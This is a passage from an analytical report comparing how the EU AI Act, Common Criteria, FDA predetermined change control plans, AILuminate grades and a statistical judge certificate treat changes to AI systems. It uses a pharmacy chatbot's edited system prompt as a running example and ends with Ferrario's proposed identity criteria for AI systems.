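| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | In addition: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
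| High-risk AI system | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness; an assessment before sale and monitoring afterwards | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Other AI systems | Bans on certain practices; chatbots must make clear that they are AI | In stages from 2 February 2025 |

Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can contest this, but the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe. The classification therefore depends on what the model could do, much as the claim that some configuration of M has a dangerous capability does. Under this rule, Anthropic could not avoid the duties for Claude Fable 5 by pointing to its classifiers.

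Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. The Act lists some high-risk purposes, such as evaluating what students have learned. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess under other EU laws. Systems with the same weights can therefore be subject to different requirements. A school tutor built on M would normally be high-risk if it marked exams. A pharmacy chatbot that gives general information probably would not be, but a program that checks each patient's medicines for dangerous combinations could be, if the law on medical devices requires an outside assessment.

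These rules were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products under other laws. The European Commission has also published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

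### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. This check is called a conformity assessment. For many systems the provider carries it out alone, while others need an outside body. A later change can make it necessary to repeat the assessment. The definition of such a "substantial modification", which the European Commission's *Article 3* gives in full, has these conditions:

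- The change happens after the system has gone on the market or into use.
- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

A strict reading of the second condition would exempt a change of purpose that the provider had planned. Recital 128 suggests otherwise, because it mentions a change of purpose without that condition. It also calls the result of such changes "a new AI system". Under Article 43, the modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if the same customer keeps using it.

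Suppose a software firm sells the program that checks patients' medicines, and assessed it with the 16-bit weights. If the firm later switches to a 4-bit copy that misses dangerous combinations more often, the change affects compliance with the accuracy requirement and is a substantial modification, unless the firm had planned for it. If the firm instead edits the system prompt so that the program also recommends doses, it changes the intended purpose even though the weights stay the same. Changing the colour of the warnings would normally affect neither compliance nor the intended purpose. The definition depends on the effect of a change, so it can cover changes to the precision, the prompt, the scaffold or the safeguards.

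The firm can avoid a second assessment by assessing both copies at the start and documenting when it will use each, because the later switch is then foreseen. The Act makes a similar allowance for systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider determined the changes in advance.

The definition does not require the provider to have made the change. If the firm's program uses an alias and the model's developer points the alias to a new version, the program changes without the firm doing anything. The definition appears to apply if the new version makes the program less accurate. A firm with a high-risk system therefore has a good reason to use a fixed snapshot. Article 25, as amended in 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the model's supplier, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The firm could use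 this agreement to secure notice of updates.

Customers can become providers too. If a pharmacy itself replaces the weights file and the change is a substantial modification, Article 25 makes the pharmacy the provider. The software firm is then no longer the provider of "that specific AI system", but it must supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. The same rule applies if a pharmacy gives an ordinary chatbot a high-risk purpose, except that the chatbot's original provider doesn't have to help if it had clearly ruled out such a change.

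The definition of substantial modification partly addresses the problem of many small changes, because the initial conformity assessment serves as a fixed reference. But a provider may still assess each change's effect on compliance separately. Ten changes could each be harmless alone but together make the program unreliable, and the definition does not state whether the provider must consider their combined effect. Guidance may settle this, but CERRE, a research centre on European regulation, reported in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) that the Commission was still developing guidelines on substantial modification.

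### Systems that are already on the market

High-risk systems that companies put on the market before the new dates are exempt from most of the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. According to the amending regulation, the exemption covers every unit of the same "type and model" as long as the design stays the same. If the maker of an exam-marking system sells one copy in November 2027, it can sell identical copies in 2028 without a conformity assessment.

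Here "model" seems to have its everyday sense, as in a model of car, not a set of weights. The rule applies to the type and not to each copy, so it is clear for identical copies but less clear when configurations differ. If the second school gets its own system prompt, the maker has to decide whether the system is still the same type with an unchanged design, and the regulation defines neither "type" nor "model".

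The exemption is one of the few provisions in the Act that depend on whether two systems existing at the same time count as the same system. Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the Act has a test for whether a system remains the same over time (substantial modification), but no test of its own for whether two systems are the same at one time.

The rules on substantial modification would not have covered Grok's new instructions in July 2025, even if they had already applied. A general chatbot on a social network is not normally a high-risk system, so it has no conformity assessment to repeat. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider belongs to the same group of companies as the model's developer, as well as AI on very large online platforms. The office would probably handle a similar incident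 today, but it would have to rely on duties other than the rules on substantial modification.

### How long a model remains the same model

For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines count a much broader range of versions as the same model. A model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the first stage of training, which builds its general abilities. Anything the provider then develops from that run, before or after release, is the same model. The guidelines mention distillation, quantisation and weight merging as techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

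This rule is close to the earlier criterion for "the same trained model". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model under it, and so are the three versions of Beam that Reflection released. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 would also be one model if they came from the same pre-training run, even though their scores on the prime-number test were very different.

Calling all these versions one model keeps the provider responsible for them, but it does not make a test of one version valid for the rest. The provider must keep the technical documentation up to date for as long as the model is in use and, if the model poses systemic risks, must keep assessing those risks. A company cannot avoid these duties by describing its latest update as a separate model.

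The broad definition can also benefit a provider. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply this deadline to the model's whole life. If a company released a model in June 2025 and trained it further in 2026, it still counts as the same model and keeps the later deadline. By contrast, a high-risk system loses its exemption if its design changes significantly.

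Merging causes a logical problem for the guidelines' rule on what counts as the same model. Suppose a company averages the weights of two of its models, A and B, which came from separate pre-training runs, to produce a third model, C. Because C is a development of both, a literal reading of the guidelines makes it the same model as both A and B, even though A and B are different models. The simplest solution for companies maintaining documentation would be to keep C in the records of both models, but the guidelines do not discuss this option.

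The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the date as 18 July 2026, but the Commission's own page gives 2025, so the later date is probably a mistake and not evidence of a revision.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Different rules apply when another company changes the model. The Commission considers that company the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the guidelines use compute:

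compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

*EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, explains that this threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider. That provider could exceed it many times and still have the same model.

Take a model whose training used 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that modifies it passes the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The guidelines explain why the threshold is relative by means of a common approximation for language models:

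C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. If the model has 100 billion weights, its training data came to about 50 trillion fragments. Further training also takes six operations per weight per fragment, so the modifier passes the threshold after about 17 trillion fragments, a third of the original number. A fixed threshold would be stricter for large models, since training on the same new data takes more compute when there are more weights.

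If the modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other models. A company that uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations to modify the model in the example would therefore become a provider if it could neither find nor estimate the original figure, but not if that figure was public.

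A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has duties that cover only the modification and the data used for it. The model in the example exceeds 10²⁵ operations, so its modifier would have to notify the Commission and take on all the duties for models with systemic risk. The guidelines state that few modifications may reach the threshold at present. They do not explain how to count a series of modifications. If ten companies in turn each added a tenth of the original training compute, together they would have added as much compute as the original training used, but none would have passed the one-third threshold.

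### A quantised copy under the compute threshold

Suppose a third party makes a 4-bit copy of the same model and uses a million word fragments of sample text to choose the rounded values. Running text through a model takes about two operations per weight and fragment, because nothing has to work out how to adjust the weights, as training does:

2 × 10¹¹ weights × 10⁶ fragments = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations

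The threshold of 10²⁵ is fifty million times higher. Methods such as GPTQ need some extra calculation, but far too little to reach the threshold, and plain rounding without sample text needs even less. Fine-tuning also takes relatively little compute. Training the model on ten million fragments of harmful answers would take 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold.

In Kadadekar's tests of much smaller models, some quantised copies lost most of their refusals. If the same happened here, the compute figure would not reveal it. Compute is a reasonable guide to how much a model could have learned, since learning new abilities normally takes a lot of training, but it is a poor guide to how far the model's refusals have weakened. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities.

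Still, the compute threshold has practical advantages. A company can calculate its compute before it starts, but it has to test the model to find out whether its behaviour has changed. Thousands of people publish quantised copies, and most could not carry out the duties of a provider. A threshold based on behaviour would either require them all to run tests or leave them unsure whether they had those duties.

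The threshold is also only indicative. The underlying criterion is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. The European Commission could therefore argue that a copy without refusals meets the criterion even though the modification used little compute. That would be hard to argue, because its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

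### Other duties that could cover the copy

If the model's developer makes the 4-bit copy itself, the copy is part of the same model, and the developer has to include it in its continuing assessment of systemic risks. Copies made by others may also matter to that assessment. The Commission justifies the compute threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should consider smaller modifications that it can foresee, and a company that publishes its weights can expect people to quantise them.

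A high-risk system must meet the accuracy and robustness requirements with whichever copy of the model it contains. A firm that builds its system on the 4-bit copy must therefore assess the system with that copy, and one that switches to it later may need a new assessment.

The Act's bans apply regardless of compute. From 2 December 2026, they cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A system not meant for this can still fall under the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The 2026 regulation lists refusal training among the safeguards. If quantisation removed an image model's refusals, a company that sold a product using the quantised copy would need another safeguard.

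A pharmacy whose chatbot only gives general information has less protection. Suppose the chatbot runs on a free 4-bit copy of an open model whose training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The original developer does not have to write documentation for builders, because the Act exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk. The person who made the copy used far less compute than the threshold, and the chatbot is not high-risk, so nobody has a specific duty under the Act to test whether the copy still refuses to explain how to make a poison.

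### Similarly safe models in the Code of Practice

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the duties for general-purpose models. Its chapter on systemic risks, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), was written by independent experts and describes how a company should assess a model before release and when it must do so again. In a note reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs say they expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have these duties.

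A company that releases a new model may save some work by comparing it with a "safe reference model". A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code appeared, or if it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report. In both cases, the company must also know enough about the reference model's design, behaviour and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

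The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets these conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On benchmarks relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

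The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. If it trained a small new model mainly on programming, the model might be similarly safe with respect to biological weapons but not cyberattacks.

The rule lets a company rely on the earlier assessment only in part. The company must still assess the new model, but it does not need the independent outside evaluators that the Code otherwise requires for that risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety documents.

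The condition on benchmarks suits dangerous skills, for which a lower score is safer, better than it suits refusals. A new model could score lower than the reference model on every test of biological knowledge but refuse far fewer harmful requests. The last condition should prevent the company from calling such a model similarly safe, but it depends on what the company knows. A company that had not compared how often the two models refuse might honestly report that it knew of no difference. The Code would be stricter if it required tests of safeguards as well as skills.

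Small differences could also accumulate if each new model in a series served as the reference for the next, so it would be safer to compare every new model with the first.

### Changes that require a new assessment

The rule on similarly safe models compares two models. When a company changes a model that it has already released, the Code requires a new assessment if the company has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues give examples of such grounds:

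- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance because of further training, new tools or more computing power while it runs.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into materially different systems.
- A serious incident or a near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
- New findings have cast doubt on the original tests.

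If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

These grounds have no compute threshold, and several can apply without any change to the weights. For example, changing two settings roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at games, which would not require a new risk assessment. If the same change had tripled its success at cyberattacks, its capabilities would have changed materially. A company following the Code would then have to repeat the assessment before offering those settings to customers, even though the Commission would still consider it the same model.

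## What certificates name in security, medicine and AI safety

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must decide which changes require a new assessment. Certifiers of security products and regulators of medical devices face the same decision, and benchmark makers and statisticians have more recently proposed certificates for AI. These schemes differ in what their certificates name and in which changes can be made without invalidating them.

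To compare the schemes, suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has passed under each of them, and the pharmacy then adds one line to its system prompt: "Keep answers short and do not alarm customers." The weights, precision, scaffold and safeguards stay the same, but the model may now leave out some warnings about dangerous drug combinations.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The manufacturer writes a document called the security target, which identifies the product and its version, defines what the evaluators will examine, and lists the security claims. What they examine is called the target of evaluation, and it can be smaller than the product on sale. For example, a certificate for a firewall program may exclude the computer that runs it. The manufacturer's instructions describe how to set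 up the product as the evaluators tested it, and a customer who chooses other settings is no longer using the evaluated configuration.

Countries that recognise one another's certificates have agreed on minimum rules for certified products that change. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets them out. (CCDB is the board that maintains the standard.) The board issued a later version, 3.1, in February 2024, which Japan's scheme has translated as *保証継続* (2024), so the current procedure may differ in detail. In the 2021 version it works like this:

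1. The developer tests the changed product, works out which pieces of the original evidence the change affects, and records this in an impact analysis report.
2. The authority that issued the certificate reads the report and decides whether the effect on assurance is minor or major. Assurance means the grounds for confidence that the product meets its security claims.
3. If the effect is minor, the authority adds the new version to a list attached to the certificate and publishes a report of the changes. The old certificate then applies to the new version too.
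4. If the effect is major, an independent evaluator examines the changed product, reusing earlier results that still apply. If it passes, it gets a new certificate and becomes the baseline for later changes.

Whether a change is minor or major depends on its effect on the assurance, so a tiny change can be major and an extensive one minor. Renaming the product is minor, and new hardware outside the boundary usually is too if it connects to the target in the same way. Adding or removing a claimed security function is major. A bug fix can be either. CCDB concedes that there is "no fixed method" for telling minor changes from major ones, because nobody can foresee every change to every product.

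In one of its examples, a developer at EAL1, the lowest level of evaluation, can alter the source code without affecting the documents that the certificate is based on, so the change can count as minor. A developer can therefore change more under the old certificate when the evaluators examined less. Similarly, if a chatbot's evaluators never recorded its system prompt, a new prompt would not affect any of their evidence, although the developer would still be expected to test the new prompt.

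CCDB requires a re-evaluation when several minor changes together have a major effect on security. IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, tells developers who repeatedly go through the maintenance procedure to check the total change from the originally certified version, not just the latest change. Maintenance under the old certificate normally ends two years after certification, though the authority can lengthen or shorten that period.

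A certificate can also become unreliable while the product stays the same, because attackers invent new methods. Maintenance does not cover this, but the holder can ask for a re-assessment, in which the original laboratory tries newer attacks on the unchanged product. If the product passes and the holder publishes the report, the certificate lasts longer. If it fails and the holder keeps the report private, the authority moves the certificate to an archive of those no longer valid. A holder who expects to fail therefore has little reason to ask. A chatbot would need re-assessment whenever someone found a new kind of jailbreak.

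Common Criteria evaluators usually check functions such as access control, not medical advice, so certifying the pharmacy chatbot's warnings would be an unusual use of the scheme. Suppose they did certify the chatbot, with its system prompt inside the boundary and a claim that it warns customers about dangerous combinations. The certificate would remain valid for the old version, which the pharmacy no longer runs, and the new version would be uncertified until the authority accepted it. A line about not alarming customers is directly relevant to the claim, so the authority would have good reason to call the change major. If the prompt was outside the boundary, the certificate would probably remain valid after the change, but it would cover something else, such as the login system, rather than the chatbot's warnings.

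### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software, before they go on sale. A manufacturer normally has to apply again for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for AI software, which manufacturers may want to retrain often. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to include a predetermined change control plan in their applications. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* requires the device to be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot use a plan as a promise to repair an unsafe device later.

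The current guidance for AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025), three FDA officials, explained the previous edition in a webinar of the same title. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It should contain only a limited number, each of which the manufacturer can test.
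- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers the collection of data, retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users.
- The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

The last part is needed because changes can interact, as they can in model M's configurations.

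Paulsen and colleagues illustrate the limits of a plan with an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during a procedure that uses an imaging drug. The plan lets the manufacturer make the software faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of real lesions it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it does not flag) stay above a set level. In the first scenario, the manufacturer retrains the software by the agreed method. The software becomes 20% faster and performs about as well as before, so the manufacturer records the change and needs no new application. In the second, the manufacturer wants to use the software with a different dose of the drug. The plan does not cover this change, which could significantly affect safety, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

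A change can therefore fall outside a plan because the plan does not describe it, or because the manufacturer did not follow the agreed method or missed a pass mark. Changes that take the device beyond its intended use cannot go into a plan. The ordinary rules determine whether a change outside the plan needs a new application, and some changes are too slight to need one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the final guidance includes a flowchart for the decision.

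An authorised plan is specific to the version of the device that the FDA reviewed with it. The manufacturer generally needs a new application to alter the plan, since otherwise it could authorise its own changes by rewriting the plan. It may make a planned change everywhere or only at certain sites, so two hospitals could run different versions under one authorisation. The FDA recommends that the labelling describe the changes made so far and the device's current performance, for instance with a version history.

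Many devices reach the American market because the manufacturer shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called the predicate. If the predicate has changed under a plan, Congress requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version that the FDA originally cleared. For example, if device A has had five planned updates when a competitor applies to sell device B, the competitor must compare B with the original A, whose evidence the FDA has reviewed, and not with the fifth update. Differences can still build up from one device to the next, because B, once cleared, can be the predicate for device C.

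The FDA would probably not regulate a chatbot that gives general information, so a better example is the program that checks each patient's medicines for dangerous combinations. If the same line is added to that program's prompt, a plan that covers only retraining does not cover the change. The authorisation still applies to the program with its old prompt, but the manufacturer needs a new authorisation for the edited version if the line could significantly affect safety, as it could here.

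The manufacturer could have written a plan in advance. For example, the plan might allow it to edit the prompt to shorten the wording of warnings, provided that the program still reports at least 950 of 1,000 known dangerous combinations. The authorisation would still apply if the edited program reported 960, but the manufacturer could not release the edit under the plan if it reported 930. A plan that simply allowed "improvements to the system prompt" would be too vague, because the FDA would have no specific change to review and could not tell which tests were suitable.

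### AILuminate grades

AILuminate is a set of safety benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium. It produces a grade, not a certificate in the strict sense, but MLCommons intends the results to inform purchasers, who may use them much as they would a certificate. MLCommons calls the system being graded the "system under test". Evaluators send it prompts from twelve categories of hazard, record its answers, and have a group of specially trained AI models decide which answers violate the standard. MLCommons publishes 12,000 prompts for practice and keeps another 12,000 in each language private for the official test, so that developers cannot train on them.

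According to the OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, the system under test can be a bare model, meaning one without external guardrails, or an AI system that includes moderation filters or other safety mechanisms. The procedure is the same for both, so a reader has to check which one the evaluator connected to the test. Even then, the distinction doesn't fully identify what was tested, because a bare model could run at 16 or 4 bits, with or without a system prompt. MLCommons describes the benchmark in one place as a test of chat systems and in another as a test of a chat model.

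The grade compares the system with a reference:

| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many as the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times as many |
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of all answers |

The reference is based on the results of two of the "accessible" systems that MLCommons tested, so a system's grade depends partly on how other systems performed. If MLCommons chose safer references for a later edition, an unchanged chatbot could drop from Good to Fair.

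Suppose the reference gives 240 violating answers to the 12,000 prompts. Any system that gives between 120 and 360 is then graded Good, so two configurations of the same model could share that grade even though one gave three times as many violating answers as the other. A system with 119 would be graded Very Good and one with 121 Good, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance. "Has the same grade as" is an equivalence relation, unlike "scores about the same as", but the sharp boundaries that make it one are arbitrarily placed.

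A grade for one configuration does not establish the grade of another without further argument. If a bare model is graded Good, adding a filter might raise the grade, and a careless system prompt might lower it. The grade also leaves out much of what the tested configuration does. Each test in the safety benchmark is one prompt and one answer, so the benchmark does not cover harm that develops over a long conversation. It was also designed for general-purpose chat, not for a pharmacy's help desk or an agent that can take actions.

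The new line makes the pharmacy's chatbot a different system under test. The old grade is still accurate for the old configuration, but the pharmacy would have to rerun the test to learn the new configuration's grade. Even an identical grade would not be very reassuring, because the line could weaken the chatbot's warnings about medicines without worsening its responses to prompts about weapons or hate speech.

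MLCommons is also developing a jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much a system's safety declines under attack. In the draft version, MLCommons tests mainly open-weight models and removes their names from the report. Removing the names is sensible while the method is unfinished, but it prevents buyers from connecting any of the results to a product.

### A statistical certificate for an AI judge

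Companies increasingly use a second AI model, often called a judge or guardrail, to decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe enough to show the user. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) derives a certificate for such judges. It gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on how often the judge will be wrong about future answers.

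The simplest way to estimate a judge's error is to test it on examples it was not trained on. But labelled examples of harmful answers are scarce, and Lamb and colleagues want to use all of them for training. The judge could then memorise the right verdicts for those examples and do worse on others. To limit this, they leave an existing guardrail model unchanged and train only an adaptation to it, which they make too small to memorise much. For one judge with 8 billion weights, the smallest adaptation takes up 80 bits, about as much as ten letters of plain text.

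Let *e* be the judge's error rate on *n* labelled examples, and *r* its unknown error rate on future ones. With 95% confidence,

e × ln(e / r) + (1 − e) × ln((1 − e) / (1 − r)) ≤ [k + ln((2 + √(2n)) / 0.05)] / n

The left side measures the gap between the two error rates. On the right, *k* grows with the length of the adaptation in bits, so a longer adaptation or fewer examples allow a larger gap. The certificate is the highest value of *r* that satisfies the inequality.

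For an adaptation of 80 bits, *k* is about 63. If the judge gets 10% of the examples wrong, the certificate's upper limit on the judge's future error rate is about 27% with 792 examples, the size of the smallest dataset in the paper, and about 10.7% with 300,567, the size of the largest.

In the experiments on the largest dataset, the certified limits for five judges ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. The usual fine-tuning method made somewhat fewer errors in tests, but its adaptations were so long that its certified limit was an uninformative 100%.

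This certificate limits how often the judge is wrong, not how often the chatbot gives harmful answers. The judge could classify every answer correctly even if half of them were harmful. The limit also counts missed harms and false alarms together, so if only 2% of the chatbot's answers are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe has an error rate of 2%. The pharmacist would want a separate limit on the share of harmful answers that the judge misses.

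Lamb and colleagues are unusually exact about what has to stay fixed. The certificate holds for one distribution of prompts and answers, which depends on the chatbot's weights, its decoding procedure (including the sampling settings), its system prompt and the prompts that users send. The prompts may include jailbreaks and long conversations, as long as these occur in the labelled examples just as they do in use. If any of these conditions changes, the company has to recompute the certificate by collecting new answers, labelling them correctly and running the judge on them. It does not have to retrain the judge.

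Adding the line to the pharmacy's prompt therefore ends the certificate's coverage immediately, even though the judge hasn't changed. The new answers are shorter, and the judge may be worse at detecting missing warnings than dangerous instructions. Its error rate may stay the same, but the old calculation doesn't show that. On paper this is the strictest of the four schemes, since it doesn't allow even minor changes.

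It is also the easiest to break by accident. During flu season, customers may ask different questions, which changes the distribution of prompts even if the pharmacy changes nothing, and no version number would record the shift. The pharmacy could keep checking whether recent questions resemble those in the certified sample, but the formula doesn't specify how much difference is too much.

### Precision, prompt and scaffold

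None of the four schemes requires a certificate to list an AI product's precision, system prompt and scaffold. A Common Criteria security target or a medical device description could name all three, depending on what the manufacturer counts as part of the product and what the authority asks for. An AILuminate grade applies to whatever system the evaluator connected to the test.

The statistical certificate comes closest. It requires the system prompt to stay fixed, and a 4-bit copy of the chatbot presumably counts as a change because its weights are different. Lamb and colleagues do not mention scaffolds, but they allow the source of the answers to consist of several models, so a scaffold could be treated as part of that source. The certificate covers a specific version of the judge, with its adaptation already rounded to a few bits and compressed, so it applies to the copy that the company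 runs and not to a more precise original. But this is a research method tested on public datasets, and a pharmacy can't simply buy such a certificate for its chatbot.

A buyer can ask for these details to be included in the contract or test report. For an agent, she would also need a list of its tools and permissions, because an agent that can only search the pharmacy's stock may otherwise have the same settings as one that can order medicines.

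### Audits of developers

An auditor can also examine a company instead of a product, as in the audits of developers under Illinois's SB 315. Such an audit can show whether the company follows its own safety procedures, such as testing each new model and reporting serious incidents. Its findings describe how people in the company work, so they can remain true through many changes of weights and prompts.

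The pharmacy's new line would not affect an audit of the model's developer, because the pharmacy wrote the line and the auditor never examined the pharmacy's chatbot. For the same reason, the audit does not show how well the chatbot works. A developer with excellent procedures can still supply a model that performs badly at 4 bits in somebody else's scaffold. A good product certificate for one configuration, however, is no evidence that the developer will test the next version properly. Ideally, a buyer would have both an audit and a product certificate, and the audit is most useful to her if it checks whether the developer records which configuration it tested.

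California's AB 1405 is one step further removed from the product because it concerns a register of AI auditors. An entry would identify a person or firm that audits AI. It would not mean that any developer had passed an audit or that a particular chatbot was safe. If a salesman told the pharmacist that "a registered auditor" had examined the model, he would still have to tell her which configuration the auditor had tested.

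## Proposed tests for whether two AI systems count as the same

Certifiers of security products, regulators of medical devices and benchmark makers each have their own rules about which changes matter. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes a single rule for all AI systems. He argues that AI systems fall into sortal kinds, each with its own identity criterion. Under his rule, having the same weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for two systems to count as the same.

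### Function, profile and level

Many philosophers have doubted that artefacts such as chairs and ships have precise identity criteria. One precise rule would be that x and y are the same artefact only if they have exactly the same parts, but then a car would become a different car whenever its owner replaced a tyre. In 2009, the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas proposed a looser rule called function+. Under this rule, artefacts belong to the same kind if they have the same function. They are the same artefact within that kind if they also share an operational principle (the rules for how the parts work together) and a normal configuration (the arrangement that engineers generally think best carries out the principle). An aeroplane and a rocket both fly, so they belong to the kind "flying artefacts", but they work on different principles, so they are not the same artefact.

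Ferrario thinks AI systems need a modified version of this rule. What counts as working correctly varies from one setting to another, and for most AI systems engineers have no agreed best arrangement of parts. He therefore keeps the function and replaces the other two conditions with trustworthiness, by which he means a system's ability to meet commitments that people have set for it in advance. His account has three parts:

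- The techno-function is the technical task that the designers built the system to do, such as predicting a credit score from financial data.
- The trustworthiness profile is the list of commitments, which he calls contracts. One contract might require accuracy above 90%, and another might limit the rate of false alarms in every demographic group to 7.5%.
- The trustworthiness level is a number that summarises how well the system meets its contracts at a given time.

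The synchronic criterion, for two systems at one time, is:

x and y are the same system at time t if and only if they have the same techno-function, the same profile and the same level at t

The diachronic criterion, for one system over time, is:

x at time t₁ is the same system as x at time t₂ if and only if its techno-function, profile and level are the same at both times

In a simple example, the level depends only on accuracy. It is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if accuracy is between 70% and 90%, and 0 if it is lower. Two systems with accuracies of 96% and 91% both have level 1 and can be the same system. If one of them falls to 89%, its level drops to 0.5 and they are no longer the same.

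Ferrario treats a trained model as one part of an AI system, so sharing a weights file does not make two products the same. In one of his examples, a company offers its chatbot in a second country, where it retrains the model on local data, adds a content filter and accepts a new contract on user safety. The chief executive calls the result another version of the same system, while the engineers say there are now two systems. Under the criterion, the engineers are right because the profiles differ.

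The 2025 definition applies only to systems that went into use at the same time. Taken literally, it would not cover the pharmacy's chatbot and a copy that an evaluator had started a month earlier. The version in Ferrario's later paper on the EU AI Act omits this condition.

### A hospital triage system and two airport scanners

In that paper, Ferrario applies the criteria to two cases. In one, an emergency department uses an AI system to sort patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of a respiratory disease that mainly affects older people then makes new patients differ from those in the training data. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight on the hospital's data. It also adds constraints to reduce unfair differences between age groups, and a feature that explains what would have changed a patient's priority. The hospital's own engineers make further changes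 without the provider's direct oversight. The provider insists the system is still the same, but many doctors want a full new assessment.

Ferrario agrees with the doctors. The fairness constraints and new explanations change the profile, and the repeated retraining suggests that the level had fallen. The system therefore did not persist, unless the original contracts provided for these changes and the level function allowed the drop in accuracy. The change of profile is the stronger reason, because accuracy remained stable in the case as described. The provider has sold the system to twelve institutions, and if the others still run the original, the synchronic criterion implies that this hospital's copy is no longer the same system as theirs.

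In the other case, public officials want to buy face-recognition systems for two airports. The vendor offers systems A and B, which use the same open-source models and passed the same tests. A is faster and costs much more per month. The officials consider them the same product, because passengers have to queue anyway. The vendor replies that A scores higher on its own index of "system operational adequacy", which includes speed.

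By Ferrario's criterion, if speed is a contract for both systems, A and B are the same as long as their levels are equal when the officials compare them. Suppose A takes half a second to identify a face and B takes one and a half seconds. If the level function only checks that the answer arrives within two seconds, the systems have the same level. If it gives extra credit for answers within one second, their levels differ. The two sides can use the criterion to see what they disagree about, but someone still has to decide how much speed should count. Since the vendor would profit from a finer scale, the officials should set the scale before they invite bids.

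*Operational Identity* (2026) describes an audit that could help in such disputes. The auditor compares the rule of sameness an organisation declares with the one its procedures follow, and looks for a pair of things that only the procedures treat as different. A and B would be such a pair if the vendor declared them one system in its compliance documents but its pricing software treated them as two. The audit would expose the inconsistency but would not show which rule is correct.

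### Sameness over time and at one time in the AI Act

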